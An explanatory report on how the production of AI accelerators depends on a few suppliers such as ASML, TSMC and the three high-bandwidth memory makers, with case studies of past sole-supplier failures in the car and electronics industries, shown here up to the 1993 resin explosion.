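# Dependence on single sources of AI chips as a risk to the continuity of AI services

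## Which parts of AI computing come from a single source?

AI services such as chatbots and coding agents run in data centres on accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. General-purpose processors can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), puts the difference at several orders of magnitude. A company that serves a large model therefore needs accelerators, and it depends on every company that makes an essential part of them. Very few companies make these parts, so if a fire, an earthquake, a war or a government order stopped one of them from producing, its customers might have nowhere else to buy.

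The usual measure of such concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the industry. Providers of AI models scored about 1,150 and cloud companies 1,410. Competition was weakest in the layers that users of AI never see, with scores of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced packaging and about 10,000 for the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu gives these values as of July 2026, but most of the chip figures describe 2025, one comes from a 2021 source, and some have changed since.

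### From a design to a data centre

An accelerator begins as a design that describes its circuits in enough detail for a factory to make it. Nvidia and AMD design GPUs and sell them to other companies. Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium line with help from Marvell and Alchip, according to the research group Epoch AI.

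Akimitsu, using analysts' estimates for 2025, puts the share of accelerators from Nvidia, the leading designer, at about 86%. Nvidia's share is lower when measured by computing power. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025, gives Nvidia about 65.5%, Google roughly 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei around 5% or less each. The chart measures shipments in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Both figures can be right if the 86% is a share of money spent, as analysts' market shares usually are. In Epoch AI's price data, an H100 costs about $25,000, while Google pays about $4,300 for a TPU v6e with nearly the same peak speed. The share of computing power is the better guide to the continuity of a service, because losing a supplier reduces the computing power available.

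Chip deliveries to Google have grown fast since then. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments and about twice that of Google's deliveries in the last quarter of 2025. But the whole market has been doubling roughly every nine months, so Google's share has probably held steady since late 2025.

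The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. In the foundry's factories, or fabs, machines print the circuits layer by layer onto discs of silicon called wafers, and each wafer yields many separate dies. AI processors need very fine printing, which requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) handled about 90% of the world's fabrication at this level in 2025.

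Akimitsu places 92% of leading-edge fabrication in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. TSMC has since opened a fab in Arizona, which started making 4-nanometre chips in early 2025 and later produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's recent chip deals heap more pressure on TSMC*. Taiwan's share is probably somewhat lower now. A wafer from Arizona still needs memory and packaging before it becomes an accelerator.

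The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and mounted next to the processor, so that data arrives quickly enough to avoid delaying a model's answers. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Akimitsu's index of 4,174 corresponds exactly to Counterpoint's shares for the end of 2025, when SK Hynix still had 57%. With the newer shares, the index is about 3,900, the same concentration as a market with about two and a half equal suppliers.

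The order among the three is changing quickly. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, which would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the present boom. The Korean journalist 권 attributes part of the shift to a delay at SK Hynix (*삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). The company's newest generation of HBM, HBM4, had trouble with the timing of data signals and was late to pass qualification, the testing required before a customer will use a part. Counterpoint now expects Samsung to be the largest supplier in 2027, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026).

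Counterpoint's breakdown for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lists only the three established suppliers. The Chinese company CXMT is not among them, though it had 9% of revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the large new memory fabs will not start production until 2028.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), sets the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), cheaper conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC had about a 90% share of advanced packaging in 2025. Akimitsu's index of 8,100 is 90 squared. It is a lower bound because it leaves out the other suppliers, but even if one company held the remaining 10%, the index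 would rise only to 8,200. TSMC expanded from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses.

More companies are involved after packaging. Server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn, assemble accelerators and networking, power and cooling parts into racks. Carpinelli and colleagues describe this stage as much harder to trace than the earlier ones, with plants in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. They give no market shares for it. The racks then go to data centres, where ownership is more concentrated, though not in one company. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from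 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

| Step | Suppliers | Leader's share and date | Main location | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 1 | ASML, 100% (July 2026) | Netherlands | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Accelerator design | 5 large ones | Nvidia, 65.5% of computing power (Q4 2025) | United States | about 4,800 | Voronoi |
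| Fabrication at 3–5 nm | TSMC and two rivals | TSMC, about 90% (2025) | Taiwan | at least 8,100 | Epoch AI |
| HBM | 3 | SK Hynix, 50% of revenue (Q2 2026) | South Korea | about 3,900 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few others | TSMC, 90% (2025) | Taiwan | at least 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Server assembly | at least 8 | unknown | Asia, United States, Mexico | unknown | Carpinelli and colleagues |
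| Cloud infrastructure | 3 large ones | top three, 63% (2025) | United States | 1,410 | Akimitsu |

The index is a poor guide to whether the remaining suppliers could make up for a lost one. HBM looks much safer than packaging by its score, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and expected the shortage to last through 2027. If SK Hynix stopped production, about half of the supply would be lost, and Samsung and Micron would have little spare capacity to replace it. The index also doesn't account for where the companies are. Samsung and SK Hynix, which together took 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, are both in South Korea, and a disaster or a war there could stop both.

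### Why several designers do not make several supplies

A cloud company or AI developer can reduce its reliance on Nvidia by also buying from other suppliers. OpenAI, for example, agreed to take 6 gigawatts' worth of GPUs from AMD and to develop 10 gigawatts' worth of accelerators and networking equipment with Broadcom. (The industry often measures large orders by the electricity the equipment will draw.) Phil Burr, head of product at the optical-chip company Lumai, told Engadget he would be "very surprised" if TSMC did not manufacture the Broadcom chips.

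The other large American designers also rely on TSMC to make their AI chips. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips come from TSMC's 4-nanometre-class lines, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 from its 5-nanometre lines, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 from its 3-nanometre lines. All of them use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three makers, and most use TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon accounted for 97% of the computing power in Voronoi's chart for late 2025, and Huawei accounted for the rest. A buyer that spreads its orders over all four American companies therefore depends on four chip designers and three memory makers, but still essentially on TSMC alone for fabrication and packaging.

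Buying from several designers protects against some failures. If Nvidia found a flaw in a new chip, or gave its scarce output to other customers first, a buyer with TPUs or AMD chips would be better off than a buyer without them. But buying from several designers doesn't protect against a failure at a supplier they share, such as TSMC. The buyer may not notice this risk, because its contracts are with Nvidia and Broadcom, and TSMC may not appear in any of them.

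Samsung and Intel are the only serious alternatives to TSMC for chip designers, and Benjamin Lee, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Engadget that neither threatened TSMC's position at the time. Intel had not yet made it easy enough for outside customers to design chips for its factories, and Samsung had too few customers to run a profitable foundry. Engineers also fit each chip to one foundry's process, so designers cannot simply send the file to another factory, as the analyst group ARPU Intelligence warned in the same article.

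Dependence on TSMC varies by production step, though. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. (Its separate quarterly estimates have the CoWoS share falling to 80–85% as TSMC expanded.) The other wafers went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. If TSMC lost a fifth of its wafer output, AI companies could probably outbid phone makers for the rest, since their chips sell for much more. Losing a fifth of its packaging capacity would cut accelerator output by nearly as much, because there would be few other buyers to outbid. A total stop at TSMC would cut off both wafers and packaging. The supply of wafers that AI companies could bid away from others is also shrinking, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process and AI will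 take a larger share of the most advanced capacity.

The word "node" has two meanings in this field. People who study supply networks use it for an organisation, which they draw as a point, with arrows for supply relationships. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts some 9,700 organisations around the large AI developers in this way. TSMC is a node in such a map. Chip engineers use "node" for a generation of manufacturing process, such as 3 nanometres. An earthquake or a blockade could stop TSMC from supplying chips made on any process. A defect in the 3-nanometre process could leave three rival designers short at once by holding up AMD's MI350, Google's TPU v7 and Nvidia's Rubin, even if every company in the chain stayed open and TSMC's older lines ran normally.

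### Single sources, sole sources and the time to recover

A single source is the only supplier a buyer uses for some input, while a sole source is the only qualified supplier that exists. A designer that buys all its HBM from Micron has a single source, but could in principle switch to Samsung after months of testing. A foundry that needs EUV scanners has a sole source in ASML. TSMC is nearly a sole source for advanced packaging, because other companies do only about a tenth of the work and could not quickly take over the rest.

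A supplier can also be unavailable while its factories are running if its product hasn't passed qualification tests. When SK Hynix's HBM4 was late to pass, the company switched part of its capacity to ordinary DRAM, and any customer counting on it for HBM4 had to wait or buy from another maker.

Losing such a supplier is a different problem for a buyer from paying a high price. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result from production theory. Let *C* be the cost of making one unit of a product, *p* the price of an input and *x* the quantity each unit needs. The input's share of the cost is θ = *px*/*C*, and a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ%. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, has a θ close to zero, so its price could multiply and chip buyers would hardly notice. But China produces about 99% of the primary supply. If that supply stopped, chipmakers could not produce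 the chips that need gallium at any price, even though it is a tiny share of their cost.

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, so doubling its price would raise that cost by about two-thirds. A shortage of HBM raises the cost of accelerators and also limits how many can be finished.

The harm from a stoppage depends on the supplier's time to recover, which is how long it needs to return to full output, and its buyers' time to survive, which is how long they can keep serving their own customers using stocks, spare capacity and substitutes. If recovery takes 30 weeks and the buyers can last 20, their customers go short for 10 weeks, but if the buyers can last 40, their customers may not notice the stoppage. A supplier's size or market share is therefore not enough to determine how dangerous its failure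 would be.

In Epoch AI's model, processor dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. If wafer production stopped, dies already fabricated could supply finished accelerators for about four months. If packaging stopped, supply would last about two months. After a fab restarted, buyers would wait roughly another 16 weeks for accelerators made from its new wafers.

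### New chips and installed chips

All the shares so far, apart from those for data centres, measure the accelerators and parts that suppliers produce in a quarter or a year. AI services run on the installed base, which is every accelerator already at work in a data centre. A halt at TSMC would cut off new supply but would not switch off chips already installed. Accelerators differ in this way from fuel or electricity, which users have to keep buying to keep operating.

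New deliveries are very large relative to existing capacity, however. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) puts the latest annual growth in raw computing capacity at 2.6-fold. At that rate, about 62% of all capacity is less than a year old. Operators who lost a full year's deliveries would keep their existing capacity but would not grow to 2.6 times that amount, and many of them have presumably planned their services around the larger number.

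Both quantities are estimates, and the distinction between them is not exact. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of these figures, counts chips that suppliers have delivered, including some that are not yet running because they lack a building or a power connection. Those chips form a small reserve that a halt in production would not affect. The database also does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI considers the effect small while the stock grows this fast, because old chips make up so little of it. If deliveries stopped, nothing would replace the chips that wore out, and the omission would matter more each month.

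## What happened when a sole supplier failed in the car industry?

Carmakers have several times lost an essential part because its only supplier stopped delivering. The dates when their stocks ran out and the suppliers recovered are known, so these cases give real values for the time to survive and the time to recover. Three cases are especially useful. A fire destroyed a brake-valve factory in 1997. An earthquake in 2011 and a fire in 2021 each closed the same factory, which made microcontrollers, the small processors that each run one function of a car, such as its engine or airbags. In 2025 a dispute between governments cut off transistors and other simple chips that cost about two cents each.

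### The Aisin fire, 1997

At 4:18 a.m. on Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire broke out at a plant of Aisin Seiki, a Japanese parts maker about a fifth owned by Toyota. By nine o'clock it had almost completely destroyed the lines that made proportioning valves, which control the pressure on a car's rear brakes to help prevent skidding. The plant made 32,500 valves a day, for nearly every Toyota and for some cars from Mitsubishi, Suzuki and Isuzu, and Toyota had no other source. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) describes what happened next, based on interviews with managers at Toyota, Aisin and four other suppliers less than two months after the fire.

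The valve was the size of a cigarette packet and cost between 770 and 1,400 yen. Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles and 160 billion yen in revenue in the stoppage, or some 2.3 million yen a vehicle, so the valve made up less than 0.1% of the price of a car. Toyota had been moving towards buying parts from more than one company to avoid such stoppages. It made an exception for Aisin because the company's record on cost, quality and delivery made it very hard to replace.

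Toyota used just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only as the assembly line needs them, and had about two days of valves in stock. On Monday it shut 20 of its group's 30 assembly lines, and on Tuesday and Wednesday practically all of them. The shutdown also hurt hundreds of suppliers with undamaged factories, because Toyota had stopped taking deliveries. Mitsubishi also had about two days of valves and closed some lines on Wednesday. Isuzu had five days' worth and closed none, though it could also switch to models that used a different valve.

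Replacing Aisin's special-purpose machines could have taken months, so it asked other companies to make the valves and began faxing them design drawings on Sunday. Sixty-two companies agreed. Most had never made this valve, and one, the sewing-machine manufacturer Brother Industries, had never made a car part. Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, started volume production on Tuesday, three days after the fire. Two assembly plants reopened on Thursday and the others on Friday, with a single shift. By the following Monday the group was building 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, and a week later it reached the planned 15,500. Aisin was then making less than a tenth of the valves, and it needed until the end of March to make nearly all of them again.

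Aisin's own recovery took about two months, but Toyota's production was back to normal in little more than two weeks. Other companies could make substitutes quickly because the valve is a block of metal with precisely drilled passages, and most of them already owned machining centres, which are general-purpose machine tools that can drill and mill many kinds of part. These were slower than Aisin's dedicated lines and needed far more labour. Denso, the largest supplier in Toyota's group, assigned about 40 machining centres to the valves and made up to 2,200 a day. Taiho Kogyo, another supplier, used 50 and reached about 2,000. Together these two replaced only 13% of Aisin's normal output, so dozens of companies had to cover the rest, including a workshop with six employees that made its own drills.

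Qualification was quick too. Each company sent Aisin a prototype for approval and then delivered its machined valves. Aisin did the final assembly and inspection, so Toyota was still receiving valves from a supplier it knew and didn't have to approve 62 new ones. The design was also mature, and Aisin had few secrets to protect.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet attribute the recovery more to the companies' working habits than to the simplicity of the part. Toyota's suppliers had spent years solving production problems together, and they started making valves without agreeing who would pay. (Aisin later reimbursed their direct costs, and Toyota gave its direct suppliers more than 15 billion yen on top.) These habits probably helped a lot. But the interviews were with companies that had succeeded, and goodwill would have achieved little without suitable machines, since many other companies declined to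 help because they judged their equipment or skills insufficient.

The fire cost Aisin 7.8 billion yen. Toyota said it made up most of the lost production through overtime and holiday shifts, but Nishiguchi and Beaudet still expected losses of 20 to 30 billion yen. According to unconfirmed reports at the time, Toyota planned to keep buying almost all its valves from Aisin. A car has over 30,000 parts, and keeping a safety stock of every one would have cost too much.

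### The Naka chip factory, 2011 and 2021

A chip factory is much harder to replace than a valve line. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 completely stopped the Japanese company Renesas' fab at Naka, north of Tokyo. The fab mainly made microcontrollers for cars at the time, according to Electronics B2B. It had only about 15% of Renesas' wafer-processing capacity. Economists have since used the earthquake to measure how far such shocks spread.

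Renesas first told customers by letter that it hoped to restart in July, with some limitations. Other companies sent workers to help with the repairs, and Renesas moved the date for the first line to mid-June and then to the beginning of June. One line resumed mass production on 1 June and the other on 6 June, nearly three months after the earthquake. Renesas expected shipment capacity to return to its pre-earthquake level only at the end of September, even with extra supply from its other factories and from outside foundries.

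Shipments lag production because a wafer spends weeks or months in a fab, going through hundreds of steps, and its chips then have to be tested and packaged. If the whole process takes *L* weeks, and *W*(*t*) is the number of wafers that enter the fab in week *t*, then shipments are roughly

*S*(*t*) = *W*(*t* − *L*).

If a fab starts no wafers for ten weeks, shipments also stop for ten weeks, but the gap begins and ends later because wafers take time to become finished chips. Customers get some warning, since chips already past the damaged stage can still be finished, but they also have to wait after the repairs are complete. In *UPDATE 2* (2011), Renesas expected to start a normal number of wafers by the end of July but to restore normal supply only at the end of October, a date it later brought forward to September. Epoch AI allows for a similar delay of 16 weeks between fabricating a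 processor die and shipping the accelerator.

Ten years later, on 19 March 2021, a copper-plating machine at Naka caught fire, affecting 23 machines in one building. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) reported that production had restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of the former capacity and that the company aimed for 100% by the end of May. It had reached 88% by then, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021). The last replacement machine, a wafer polisher, had arrived only on 27 May and still had to be set up. Production returned to its old level on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, but Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) put the recovery of shipments around the third week of July.

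| Date in 2021 | Days after the fire | State of the damaged building |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 0 | Fire stops production |
| 17 April | 29 | Restart at just under 10% of capacity |
| 31 May | 73 | 88% of capacity |
| 24 June | 97 | 100% of capacity |
| Third week of July | about 120 | Shipments expected back to normal |

A fire in part of one building disrupted supply for about four months, even though Renesas could get most of the machines it needed within six weeks. For products that could be made at other sites, Renesas expected substitute production to cover 98% of two months' output, up from an earlier forecast of 90%. Buyers of products that only the damaged building could make had to wait for the repairs.

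The fire also came during a worldwide chip shortage, when carmakers were already waiting for chips. When the pandemic closed car plants and showrooms in the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers sold the capacity to other customers, including computer makers, who needed more chips because people were working from home. Car sales recovered within months, but when carmakers ordered again, they had to wait for a free production slot and then for the chips to be made.

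Carmakers couldn't always get the chips they needed by paying more. When chips are scarce, suppliers often choose how to divide them among customers, and don't decide on price alone. This practice, called allocation, tends to favour customers with large and steady orders. A carmaker that had cancelled orders looked riskier to suppliers than a computer maker that had kept buying. An AI company that cut its accelerator orders during a downturn could lose its place in the same way.

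Hazarika (2025), writing for the research firm S&P Global Mobility, describes the 2020–2021 shortage as systemic because it affected microcontrollers, analogue chips and foundry capacity at many suppliers at once. Companies made it worse by stockpiling. It is therefore hard to say how much of the car production lost in 2021 was due to the Naka fire. The fire cut supply when customers had little stock and other chipmakers had little spare capacity, so it probably did more damage than it would have done in 2019.

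### Nexperia, 2025–2026

After the stoppages of 2021, carmakers promised to buy from a wider range of suppliers, DW reported. The next shortage began at Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, basic parts that control currents on almost every circuit board. It ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025), and had revenue of about $2 billion, so the average price is just under two cents.

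S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* estimates that a car built in Europe contains at least 2,000 parts of these kinds, up to 600 of which could come from Nexperia. At the average price, 600 parts cost about $11. Hazarika estimates that Nexperia has only about 5% of the world market by revenue for cars' discrete chips, such as diodes and single transistors. Its share by number of chips is much higher.

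Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but it used to send most of them to China to be cut up, packaged and tested. In mid-2025, about 80% of its capacity for finished products was in mainland China, and 70% was at one plant in Dongguan.

The crisis began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to any company more than half owned by a firm on its restricted list. Wingtech had been on that list since December 2024. The next day the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. This allowed him to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government said it acted because of concerns that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign company. On 4 October China's commerce ministry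 barred Nexperia's Chinese units and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished products without a licence. On 7 October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed the voting rights in Wingtech's shares under an administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had brought the case, and the government says it had no part in it.

China's export ban cut off the supply; the Dutch order itself hadn't stopped any production. The company then split internally. Tom's Hardware's *Europe's carmakers warn of chip shortage as Nexperia halts China-bound wafer shipments* reports that Nexperia stopped sending wafers to its Chinese packaging plant in October. Nexperia disputes part of this, saying that it supplied wafers throughout October, that its Chinese units refused to pay for them, and that those units should have had enough stock for several months. In either case, the European fabs and the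 Chinese packaging plant no longer worked as one company.

Carmakers and their suppliers had more stock than Toyota had in 1997. S&P Global Mobility's sources expected most suppliers' stocks to last until the end of October. The European carmakers' association ACEA expected the approval of new suppliers to take "several months" and stocks to last "only a few weeks", according to European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*. The forecast for stocks was close, and Honda cut production in the United States and Canada from 27 October and halted its Mexican plant on 28 October, 24 days after the export ban, according to Reuters' *Honda Resumes Normal N. America Production* (2025).

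Honda built 53,646 vehicles in North America that November, compared with 137,161 a year earlier. Its production report gives no cause for the fall, but its chief financial officer, Eiji Fujimura, told investors that Honda would lose 110,000 vehicles in the region in the financial year because of the chip shortage, according to WardsAuto. Honda estimated the damage to its annual operating profit at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. An executive blamed the company's reliance on a single supplier for some parts, according to World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. The parts maker ZF also cut output, and Bosch reportedly took wafers from Europe to China itself, which Verdict describes as costly and unsustainable.

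Nexperia's parts are among the easiest chips to replace, because they follow common standards and Infineon, Onsemi, STMicroelectronics and others make equivalents. Even so, a carmaker has to requalify each electronic control unit that contains a new part and repeat its safety tests. Nexperia's range is also so broad that a customer would probably need several suppliers to replace all of it. In 1997 Toyota had needed one kind of valve, though in over 100 versions, and Aisin checked each valve. In 2025 each company had to search for many different parts while its competitors were trying to buy the same ones.

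Honda restarted production in the second half of November, partly by using alternative components. Its Mexican plant at Celaya returned to normal on 24 November, according to MarkLines' *Honda plant in Celaya resumes normal operations*. Earlier that month, after a trade deal between the United States and China, the Dutch government reported in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* that China would let supplies resume. The minister suspended his order on 19 November.

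S&P Global Mobility was only partly right when it suggested in October that a political shortage might end quickly because nobody would have to build new capacity. China agreed to lift the barrier within about five weeks, but the court's measures stayed in force and the two halves of Nexperia did not reunite. Nexperia sold wafers directly to customers as a workaround and began to expand its packaging elsewhere. Deliveries were still recovering in July 2026, when *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026) reported that customers were getting more capacity each week after months of scarcity.

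The Chinese side had the opposite problem, because it could package chips but had lost its European wafers. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports that the Chinese side had set up complete supply chains within China for two product groups by August 2026. Both halves of the company have spent about a year trying to replace the work the other used to do.

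On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to interfere with Nexperia's business, with fines of up to 300 million euros in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. It has called a plan to give outside investors control of Nexperia's non-Chinese business "expropriation", which the court-appointed officials deny. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

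Nexperia's sales figures for 2025 give little idea of the harm to its customers, one of which the shortage cost about $1 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia's revenue fell by only about 1%, although it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses. The fall was small partly because the interruption came late in the year.

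Chip supply for carmakers is tight again, this time partly because of AI. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, called the company "totally oversubscribed" in November 2026. He said some competitors had moved capacity away from basic chips, and that demand from AI data centres and robotics was absorbing capacity, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Carmakers are again a low priority for chip suppliers, while companies that buy chips for AI are near the top.

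### Which case is closest to an accelerator?

| | Aisin, 1997 | Naka, 2011 | Naka, 2021 | Nexperia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fire | Earthquake | Fire | Export ban, then a split within the company |
| Customers' stock | About 2 days | Unknown | Unknown, during a general shortage | A few weeks |
| Substitutes | 62 companies with general-purpose machines | Renesas' other factories and outside foundries | Other production sites, for some products | Standard parts from rivals, after requalification |
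| Supplier's recovery | About 2 months | Over 6 months for shipments (forecast) | About 4 months for shipments (forecast) | Incomplete after a year |
| Reported cost to one carmaker | 20–30 billion yen (Toyota) | Unknown | Unknown | 150 billion yen (Honda) |

The size of the stock doesn't explain why some carmakers were disrupted for longer than others. Toyota had only two days of valves and lost a few days of production, while Honda's suppliers had weeks of chips and its North American plants were short for about a month. Toyota's disruption was brief because substitutes arrived almost at once. Stock is useful only if a company can find and approve a replacement before the stock runs out. In 2025 carmakers had a few weeks of stock, but approving new suppliers could take months.

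AI accelerators are most like the microcontrollers from Naka. Both take months to make on specialised machines that a factory can't quickly replace, and customers can't easily switch to another company's chip. Aisin's valves are a poor comparison, because a workshop with general-purpose tools can't make a 3-nanometre processor or a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even with the accelerator's full designs, a manufacturer would still need a fab with the right process.

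Accelerator production would probably take longer to recover than Naka did. Renesas could move part of the work to its other factories and to outside foundries, and it found most of its replacement machines within weeks. TSMC's customers would have far fewer alternative manufacturers, and only ASML could replace EUV scanners lost in a fire.

Nexperia is the better example of a supply failure with a political cause. Its fabs in Hamburg and Manchester were undamaged, but most of their wafers were packaged at a plant in another country, and that plant became unavailable within days. Wafers from TSMC's Arizona fab would be similarly stranded if they relied on packaging in Taiwan and a blockade or export ban cut it off. Nexperia's customers could turn to rivals for equivalent parts, and Honda was building cars normally again within about a month. Buyers of AI accelerators would have no comparable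 set of rival packagers.

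## What happened when a key plant failed in electronics?

Makers of computers and phones have also lost supplies from essential plants. In 1993 an explosion stopped production at the largest source of the resin that encases chips. A small fire in 2000 cut Nokia and Ericsson off from radio chips for their phones. Floods in Thailand submerged hard-disk factories in 2011, and a fire in 2013 closed a memory fab that made about a seventh of the world's output. Memory chips and disk drives trade on open markets, so we can use their prices to compare how buyers reacted to the fear of a shortage, before anyone ran out of parts, with the effects of the shortage itself.

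### The resin explosion, 1993

Chipmakers seal most chips in a black case moulded from epoxy resin. On 4 July 1993 a solvent tank exploded at Sumitomo Chemical's resin plant in Niihama, Japan, killing one person and injuring three. In *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*, Wakakura and Tamura attribute the explosion to chemicals that probably leaked through a valve and set off a runaway reaction.

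News reports put the plant's share of world supply at 60%, which is probably too high. The market-research firm Dataquest (1993) listed the output of the five Japanese makers, who controlled nearly the whole world market. Sumitomo made 7,500 of their 16,300 tonnes a year, or 46%. The other four could have made 1,200 tonnes more with idle equipment, replacing 16% of the loss.

The resin was a standard compound, so its makers could compete only on price. Tech Monitor reported that a price war in the late 1980s had left Sumitomo as the only large survivor, and that it had concentrated production in one factory to save money. Dow Chemical had closed its own resin plant in 1991. Restarting it would have cost only $3 million to $5 million, but Dow wanted Sumitomo to commit to five years of purchases first. Dow's head of epoxy production told the Chicago Tribune in *Real Chip Shortage or Just a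 Panic* that he feared Sumitomo would otherwise "come roaring back and put us out of business". A new supplier has little reason to enter the market if everyone expects a shortage to end within months.

Memory prices jumped within weeks. Tech Monitor reported that five distributors were quoting $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 early the week before. These were spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery. Large companies such as IBM and Apple bought most of their memory under long-term contracts, and a Dataquest analyst expected their costs to rise by only about $30 a computer. He expected small computer makers, which depended on the spot market, to pay $100 to $150 more. People who wanted to add memory to a computer they already owned fared worst.

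A lack of resin can have caused very little of this. Sumitomo had about two months' supply, North American users had 8 to 10 weeks' supply, and Korean chipmakers had about three months' supply of the finished moulding compound. Dataquest did not expect chip users to feel any effect for four to six months, and the memory chips on sale that summer had already been encased.

How long the stocks could last depended on how much resin other makers supplied. If users hold *s* months of stock and other sources cover a fraction *f* of what the lost plant made, the stock lasts

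*T* = *s* / (1 − *f*).

Sumitomo said it had arranged to buy more than half its usual output from other Japanese makers. If stocks covered two months (*s* = 2) and other makers replaced half of Sumitomo's output (*f* = 0.5), stocks would have lasted four months (*T*), until early November. That fits a forecast in Tech Monitor of possible shortages from early November to January. But half of Sumitomo's output was three times the idle capacity on Dataquest's list. The other makers may have supplied some of the resin by expanding production and some by diverting it from other customers. If they could replace only 16% of Sumitomo's output, stocks would have lasted about ten weeks, until mid-September.

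There is some evidence that epoxy was really scarce at about that time. Trio-Tech, a California chip-testing company, blamed a 5% fall in quarterly revenue on customers who lacked the epoxy to make their normal volume of parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trio-Tech's Earnings Dip Tied to Epoxy Shortage*. But Trio-Tech was tiny, and its quarter ended on 24 September, well after prices jumped.

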